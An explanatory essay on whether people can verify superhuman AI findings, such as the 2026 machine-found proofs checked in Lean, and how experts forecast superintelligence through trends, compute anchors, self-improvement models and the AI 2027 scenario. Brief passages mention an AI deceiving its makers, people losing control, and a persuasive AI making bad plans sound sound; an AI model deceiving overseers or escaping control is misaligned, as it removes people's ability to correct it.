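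The experiment is decent evidence that people can learn some of the new concepts a superhuman system has found. It can't show that they could learn all of them, because every concept used had already passed a teaching test, and it shows nothing about ordinary players. Even when players get better at using a concept, nobody may be able to put it fully into words. The method produces no written explanation, and the researchers warned that their own descriptions of the concepts might miss some of the depth.

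### What mathematicians made of the proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because in 2026 AI systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which most forecasters did not predict. One of these problems, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Another, all-pairs shortest paths, asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists had come to assume that no method could lower either exponent, and they used those assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

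Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The first change saves only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, before counting overheads, so its importance is theoretical. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it found the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result.

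They can explain the main idea in a few sentences. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply certain large matrices (tables of numbers). Other researchers later showed how to turn 3SUM into a question about a small selection of the entries in such a product. The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips the steps that contribute only to entries that aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

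Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a simpler proof of slightly weaker results. It starts from a piece of school algebra. Choose any values for p₁, p₂, q₁, q₂, x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and let p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. For j = 1, 2 and 3, work out

(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ,

add the three results, and subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). The answer is always p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. With p₁ = 2, p₂ = 3, q₁ = 5, q₂ = 1, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4 and y₁, y₂, y₃ = 1, 2, 3, the three results are 20, 14 and 9, which add up to 43. Subtracting 5 × 6 = 30 leaves 13, which is 2 × 5 + 3 × 1.

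This is a very long way to get 13. It is useful because the x's and y's can be anything, so a mathematician can choose them so that each product helps to compute many different answers. Someone can check the algebra in five minutes without understanding why it is useful.

Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to explore possible simplifications, and they worked on the proof with ChatGPT. This doesn't count against Deutsch's argument, which allows for tools, but it means people relied partly on AI to understand AI.

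The invariant subspace problem had a similar outcome. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. In any finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers likewise keeps some line in place (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). The problem is whether something comparable is always true in a Hilbert space, a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space. In December 2026 Claude proved that it isn't, by constructing a transformation that leaves no smaller part of the space in place. The paper is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) emphasises in the title *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). Within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation.

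Other results have been harder to understand. In August 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge settled a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere. Their paper is nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described it to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". That month, mathematicians were already talking about AI soon solving a problem that no human could explain, the worry in the title of Pastor (2026), *Estamos cerca que la IA resuelva un problema*. *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises an article in which the journalist Jordana Cepelewicz suggests that mathematicians may have to stop competing to solve problems and interpret the solutions instead.

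People may not have much time to interpret each finding. In August Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof and wrote an informal note about it. By late November the hypothesis itself had been proved, which raised the share to 100%.

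So far the evidence favours Deutsch, but it comes from systems that learned mathematics from people and often combined ideas that people already had. Coppersmith's method and the formula behind it, for example, were more than forty years old. A superintelligence might develop a new field, then another that depends on it, and so on for the equivalent of centuries before anyone asked it for an explanation. Nothing that happened in 2026 tests whether people could then catch up. The people who understood the new proofs were also specialists, and laypeople get the gist from those specialists, much as most people know about relativity.

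### Why checking can be easier than finding

People can sometimes confirm that an answer is right without being able to find it themselves. Suppose someone wants to know which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,633. They could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first one that works is 89, on the 24th attempt. But if someone tells them the answer is 89 × 97, they can confirm it with a single multiplication.

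The gap in difficulty between checking factors and finding them grows quickly with the size of the numbers. If both factors are primes with 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but trying every smaller prime would take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods exist, but much of online security has depended on those also being too slow. The person who checks the answer doesn't need to know how anyone found it, or to trust whoever did.

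A counterexample in mathematics can work the same way. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns certain formulas that move points around in space. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, the formula can be reversed by another of the same type. In July 2026 Claude found a formula in three dimensions that meets the condition but can't be reversed, and as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* points out, one valid counterexample is enough. Checking the determinant takes only calculus and patience, and a formula that sends two starting points to the same place can't be reversed. Alpöge announced the result on a Sunday afternoon, and other people had verified it by the next morning (Fortune, 2026).

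Some findings are harder to check than others. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm that a move is checkmate, but to confirm that AlphaZero's bishop detour is the best move, they would have to consider every good reply and every good answer to each of those, which is about as hard as playing like AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues had no independent source of correct answers, so they used AlphaZero's own choices.

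### What a proof checker lets an outsider rely on

A long proof is harder to check than a multiplication but easier than a chess move. Each step may be easy to check, but there can be thousands of them, and one mistake can invalidate the whole proof. While working on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles had his colleague Nick Katz go through it with him. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Historias de la IA* (2026) asks whether the proof checker Lean could now do Katz's job.

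Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a professor, an AI system or someone trying to deceive. A person who knows no mathematics can run the check and see whether the proof passes.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what this involves for the invariant subspace problem. The auditors rebuilt Claude's proof on their own computer and ran it through three separate proof-checking kernels, all of which accepted it. They looked for gaps, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", and found none. The proof depends on 55,855 definitions and earlier results but only three axioms, all standard. To test the checking itself, they withheld one of those axioms, and the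 kernel rejected the proof, as it should.

This kind of check can also settle disputes that outsiders can't judge. In 2023 a mathematician posted a 13-page paper that claimed to prove the opposite answer to the invariant subspace problem. *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* (Brownlowe, 2023) explained the claim to general readers, but those readers couldn't tell whether it was right. If the Lean proof is sound, that paper is wrong, and so is another from the same year.

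A checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. In the 1980s, mathematicians found counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader family than Hilbert spaces that have distances but not necessarily angles. If Claude's formal statement had used "Banach" where it should have used "Hilbert", the proof could have passed every check while establishing a result known for forty years. The auditors therefore traced each term in the statement back to its definition. They also removed the requirement that the subspaces be "closed", a change that makes the theorem false, and confirmed that the proof then failed.

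It helps if someone else writes the formal statement before there is a solution, because nobody can then adjust the question to fit the answer. Google DeepMind publishes Lean statements of the invariant subspace problem and several variants. The exact wording matters because in non-separable Hilbert spaces, which are larger, the answer is the opposite of the one Claude found, and the proof takes only a couple of lines.

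An outsider still has to trust the shared library of definitions, the kernels, and whoever checked the formal statement against the problem in ordinary language, but that is much less to trust than the whole proof. The Lean files for the invariant subspace result contain 3,753 lines, but the theorem's statement takes only a few. Several mathematicians with no stake in the result can read those lines and say whether they match the original problem.

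### Where there is no checker

There is no equivalent of Lean for strategy, policy or ethics. Suppose a superintelligence advised a government to close half its hospitals and spend the money on preventing disease. A formal proof that people would be better off would need a definition of "better off", which people disagree about, and axioms about how patients, doctors and voters will behave, which nobody has. A computer could check that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but people would be arguing about the assumptions.

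People can also check a finding by acting on it and seeing what happens, but this is slower. A country can't repeat a decade the way players can test a chess strategy over a thousand games, so if it closed its hospitals and health improved, something else might have caused the improvement. The results of some decisions, such as handing an army over to an AI system, might also come too late for anyone to change their mind.

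Ethical claims are harder still to check, because people can't wait and see who was right. Most people now reject moral views that their ancestors thought obvious, such as that slavery is acceptable. If a superintelligence disagreed with us about right and wrong, we couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether it had noticed something we had missed or training had given it bad values.

Even if a far more capable system explained its advice clearly, feeling that we understood it would be weak evidence that the advice was good. In mathematics, a proof checker's kernel rejects a bad proof however well it is written, but people judge political arguments largely by whether they find them convincing. A system much better than we are at explaining good plans would probably also be much better at making bad ones sound reasonable.

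People can still check parts of a plan by going over its arithmetic, looking up the studies it cites, writing down what it predicts for the next six months, and trying it in one town first. A non-expert can insist on all of these checks without being able to judge the plan as a whole. They work best when a government can carry out the plan in small steps and reverse it, and offer much less protection when the plan has to happen everywhere at once.

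## How do experts reason about AI that does not exist yet?

Experts mostly forecast superintelligent AI in four ways. They extend a measured trend, estimate how much computing power it would need, reason about what happens once AI does AI research, or write a detailed story of the next few years. These methods share inputs, so a wrong number in one can easily make another wrong. Nobody can test such a forecast on a small scale first, but people can check its parts separately.

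### Extending a trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, tracks each system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

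The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes a person, and the system usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Suppose someone wants to know when it will reach 8 hours, a full working day. The number of doublings needed is

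log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4.

If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that takes about 10 months, and if it doubles every 7 months, about 17. Both rates are close to measured ones. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole record, which starts in 2019, and at 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 8 hours from there would take 1.4 more doublings, or between 5 and 10 months. Adding this model brought the forecast forward by a doubling.

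The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a much longer wait than the trend implies. The median expert gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Most of these people must either have expected the trend to slow or not have extrapolated it. A layperson who has done the extrapolation can at least ask an expert which of these explains their forecast.

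The calculation assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate. METR found that steady doubling fits the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line does. But growth that will later level off looks like steady doubling in its early stages, and small differences in the early data can imply very different ceilings. METR has seen no sign of slowing, which is decent evidence about the next year or two but much weaker evidence about 2040.

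The measure also leaves a lot out. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than employees who know it well. An 80% success rate would be far too low for running a hospital, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

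The doubling calculation shows how much these gaps might matter. Suppose an AI system's horizon on messy office work is only 1/32 of its horizon on METR's tasks. It would then be five doublings behind, a delay of 20 to 35 months if both horizons grow at the same rate. METR has found similar growth in several other fields, starting from different levels. So the difference between the tests and real work may delay the forecast date by two or three years, but it refutes the forecast only if some essential ability isn't improving at all.

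METR's tests are also running out of difficult tasks. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set.

### Estimating the computing power

Bostrom compared computers with the brain in 1998, and in 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a much more elaborate model on the same comparison. She used it to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast is now out of date, but it is a good example of how such models work and fail.

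Cotra assumed that computing power was the main obstacle. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much calculation it took to produce a brain. She called her several answers biological anchors. The research group Epoch AI lists them, measured in single arithmetic operations, with the weight she gave to each.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
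|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short | A network as powerful as a brain that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
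| Neural network, long | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous activity of our ancestors since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. Then she estimated when someone could afford that much computation. She assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. In the model, transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

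Anyone with a calculator can redo a crude version of Cotra's forecast. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. The medium anchor is 300 billion times that. If "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows 3.6-fold a year, a developer reaches that anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, reaching the anchor takes 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and because some of her anchors were very high.

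According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's Bio Anchors model assumed growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the real figure was 10.7-fold. Cotra was nearly right about spending and prices, but she didn't account for companies running each training session for longer. Her worst error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%.

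She had based that number mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow problems with a clear score. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, and image recognition was by then an easy task.

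A layperson could not have supplied the right figure. But Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on that part than on any other. Anyone could read that and change the number to see how far the date moved. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong things.

Other critics targeted the anchors, which do look strange. The evolution anchor, for instance, treats our average ancestor as having the brain of a nematode worm. But errors in the anchors affect the forecast less than one might expect. If effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, a requirement a thousand times higher than an anchor makes the date only about three years later, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

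Cotra's model depends most heavily on the idea that enough computing power, with steadily improving algorithms, will produce the ability. Yudkowsky rejected this because he thought that nobody knew enough for the anchors to mean anything, and that some new approach would make the calculation obsolete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such approach has appeared and that the model, with its growth rates corrected, points to about 2030, which matches current expectations. This match is only partly reassuring, because current expectations are also forecasts. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders also think a new approach did appear in 2024, when developers found that models did much better if they could calculate for longer before answering. That improved AI in a way that Cotra's count of training operations didn't capture.

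### What happens when AI does the research

Trends and computing budgets mostly describe progress that people make. The argument for an intelligence explosion is that progress would change once machines took over the work. Good's version can be written in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine does every kind of intellectual work better than any person.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
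3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines would design still better ones, and so on, until people were far behind.

People without technical knowledge can see that step 3 follows from the first two and that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if it could, the improvements might shrink. If each machine is better than the one before by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, no machine in the series will be more than 22% better than the first.

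The philosopher David Chalmers based his argument in *The Singularity* (2010) on three premises. The first, equivalence, is that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves. The second, extension, is that people, or the AI itself, will then extend the same method to build more intelligent AI. The third, amplification, is that the more intelligent AI will lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step, and he made an exception for "defeaters" such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

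To support equivalence, Chalmers argued that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate engineering should be able to as well. Extension requires a method of making AI that people can keep improving. Copying a human brain exactly might produce equivalence but offer no way to go further. Amplification requires the most, that an increase in intelligence bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers thought that denying this was perhaps the best way to resist his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who replied to him in a journal concentrated on it.

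Yudkowsky treats this as an economic question about how fast intelligence grows when someone reinvests it in making more intelligence. In a very simple model, the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and an AI twice as able does research twice as fast. Each later doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. It therefore takes *k*/2 times as long, so how fast intelligence grows depends on *k*.

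| Extra difficulty (*k*) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

With *k* = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. Real machines would hit some physical limit long before that, but a great deal could happen first. With *k* = 3, AI still improves itself, but growth slows. So AI helping to build better AI doesn't settle whether there will be an explosion.

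The model also leaves something out, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the speed of progress in software proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

With the same computers, doubling the labour speeds up research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times. If the model uses that figure instead of 2, and *k* = 1.5, the second doubling takes 12.3 months instead of 9. Growth that had been explosive now slows slightly, even though the assumption about how hard ideas are to find is the same.

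The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case against it. Most of his objections can be expressed in the model. Good ideas become harder to find, so *k* may be high. A research process goes no faster than its slowest essential part. Chips, energy and money are limited. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the inputs that produce it, just as chess computers improved much more slowly than their computing power grew. He also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied.

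These are good objections to the view that an explosion follows from the definition of intelligence, and they make slower growth a sensible default. But they don't establish the value of *k*, or how much a shortage of computers would slow AI researchers. Someone has to measure both, and when Thorstad was writing, AI did too little research for anyone to try.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure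 were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate depends quite heavily on the method of analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when the tests are treated differently, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

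The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in a note at the top that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. It withheld, among other things, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need more or less that information to estimate *k* and find out which row of the table the company is in.

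Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment, and it disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. But it acknowledges that it depends on companies for future access. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and that METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but without the redacted material it left the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated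 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the finding is more significant than it sounds (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She reasons that better software is only one source of better AI, so doubling the overall pace means improving software two to three times as fast. If labour and computers matter equally, researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). Since the easiest ideas are also being used up faster, she guesses that the current figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence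 within a year.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that a company whose researchers had become faster would buy them more computers for experiments, and that accounting for these brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, improving software 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times as much labour with the same computers, but only 2.5 times as much if computing power for research also rises 2.5-fold. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that is separate from the computing power used for experiments. A layperson can follow this dispute quite well but can't settle it, because only Anthropic knows how many computers it bought for experiments.

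It is too early to call this an explosion. In the feedback model, an explosion requires doubling times that keep shrinking, and one year at twice the old pace could also be a one-off gain from better tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models could fit a single jump with Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, and that only the unreleased models rule this out. If METR measures three or four times the old pace next year, the case for an explosion will be much stronger. If it measures twice the old pace again, that will be some evidence of a limit, though weaker than it looks. Cotra points out that when ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more just to sustain that pace.

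### Writing the story out

Trend curves leave out the actions of governments and of individuals, who might panic, resign or steal the model, so some forecasters write scenarios. The best known is "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that uses AI to automate its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up.

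AI 2027 starts from the present and projects what would happen next, a few months at a time, until it reaches an ending. Its authors threw out the draft and started over several times. They drew on separate forecasts of computing power, when AI would match the best programmers, how fast research would go after that, and what goals the systems would have. They also ran war games in which people played the companies and governments. This process produced the first ending, in which the race continues and people lose control. The authors then wrote a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same story.

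Forecasters who write a scenario have to answer questions they could skip when drawing a graph, such as what a president would do on learning that a company's AI had deceived its makers. Writing a scenario also makes contradictions easier to spot. But every added detail makes the story less likely. If a scenario needs twelve developments, and each has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance of all twelve is 0.9^12, or 28%. Readers tend to feel the opposite, because people find an outcome more likely once they have pictured it, as in Carroll's election experiment. The title of AI 2027 is easy to misread in the same way. Its writers thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, and their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put its chance at one in six.

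That events won't go exactly as "AI 2027" describes is a poor objection, because "AI 2027" doesn't claim they will. A better test is whether its conclusion depends on a given detail. If the Chinese rival fell two years behind, the American company might still automate its research. But if AI couldn't do the research, hardly anything in the second half of the story could happen.

The scenario depends most on that step, and METR's trend gives a rough check on its date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the team behind the scenario guessed that AI would need a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously improve itself. If the threshold is one month of human work, or 167 hours, reaching it from the 3.1 hours of May 2026 takes about 5.7 doublings. That is 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower, so the earliest date is spring 2028. But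 the team thought each doubling might be quicker than the last. If each takes 10% less time, starting from 4 months, the wait falls to 18 months and the date moves to late 2027. These dates are rough, since the team's horizon may not correspond exactly to METR's. Still, the calculation shows that although the scenario includes spies and summits, its date depends largely on the shape of one curve. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic put reality several months ahead of the scenario.

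### Which steps need an expert

A layperson can do more of this reasoning than the subject's reputation suggests, but some of the most important steps require technical knowledge.

| Method | Needs technical knowledge | Needs only arithmetic, logic or general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Judging whether the tests are sound and whether systems cheated on them | Counting doublings, trying a slower rate, reading what kinds of task the tests include |
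| Computing power | Estimating how much calculation is enough and how fast algorithms improve | Redoing the division, changing one input at a time, noticing that an input rests on one study |
| Intelligence explosion | Estimating how much harder each advance gets and how far research depends on computers | Finding the missing premise, running the feedback model, asking who has seen the evidence |
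| Scenario | Judging whether an AI system could do what the plot requires | Multiplying probabilities, judging how companies and governments would behave, comparing dates with events |

A nurse who has watched a hospital adopt new software may know more than a machine-learning researcher about how organizations adopt new technology. Many readers of the scenario know at least as much as the people who wrote it about how a Chinese official or an American senator would react, and a diplomat could probably improve those chapters.

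Training in AI doesn't always help with the middle column either. A machine-learning professor can judge better than a layperson whether a value of *k* is reasonable, but has seen no more of Anthropic's withheld evidence than anyone else outside Anthropic and METR.

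## How accurate have experts, forecasters and the public been?

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, knew as much about the subject as almost anyone alive, but their predictions were wrong by decades. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would have proved an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

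Prominent people still make predictions like these. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five famous predictions whose deadlines had passed. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that failed include the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, which are rarely the most careful.

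Several organisations have produced better records by asking large groups the same questions about what would happen by a given date, then waiting for the outcomes. Most of the recent errors about AI in those records are in the opposite direction.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By Bridget Williams's count, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three of those questions concern benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their systems.

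| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Each result favours the group that gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities. For the Olympiad, that ratio is 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence in the experts' favour because the results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, and anyone who foresaw that would have done well on all four questions.

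The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from a habit of expecting a lot from their own field, rather than from inside knowledge.

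Across all 38 questions, experts working within their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A separate group of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about third-worst in a hundred. This is the strongest evidence that laypeople forecast such questions poorly on their own.

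However, the typical expert or superforecaster did no better than two rules that a non-expert could have followed, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that then didn't happen.

The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. For an outsider, the median of a large group is therefore usually a better guide than any favourite forecaster. The median can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares, as the Olympiad question showed.

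### One year of AI progress

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about what would happen in AI by the end of that year. Epoch AI scored their median forecasts. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second includes o3, a model that OpenAI announced around the time of the survey.

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
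| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
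| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench. The revenue forecasts were too low, and the outdated starting figure only partly explains the error. The three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low.

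Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Squaring the gaps between forecast and outcome gives 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, so the respondents did about as well as someone who answers 50% every time. Three questions are very few, but they suggest that people who can forecast a test score may not be able to forecast its consequences.

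The respondents were unusual. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Despite these high expectations for AI, they guessed only about half the actual revenue.

### Putting the same questions to experts and the public

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, allows the fairest comparison between experts and laypeople, because everyone gets the same questions and background information. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its first three surveys, with 339 experts. The members of the public aren't typical, since they had already been active in the institute's earlier studies. Experts are also paid about $167 per survey and members of the public $8, so some of the difference between their answers might come from how much effort they make.

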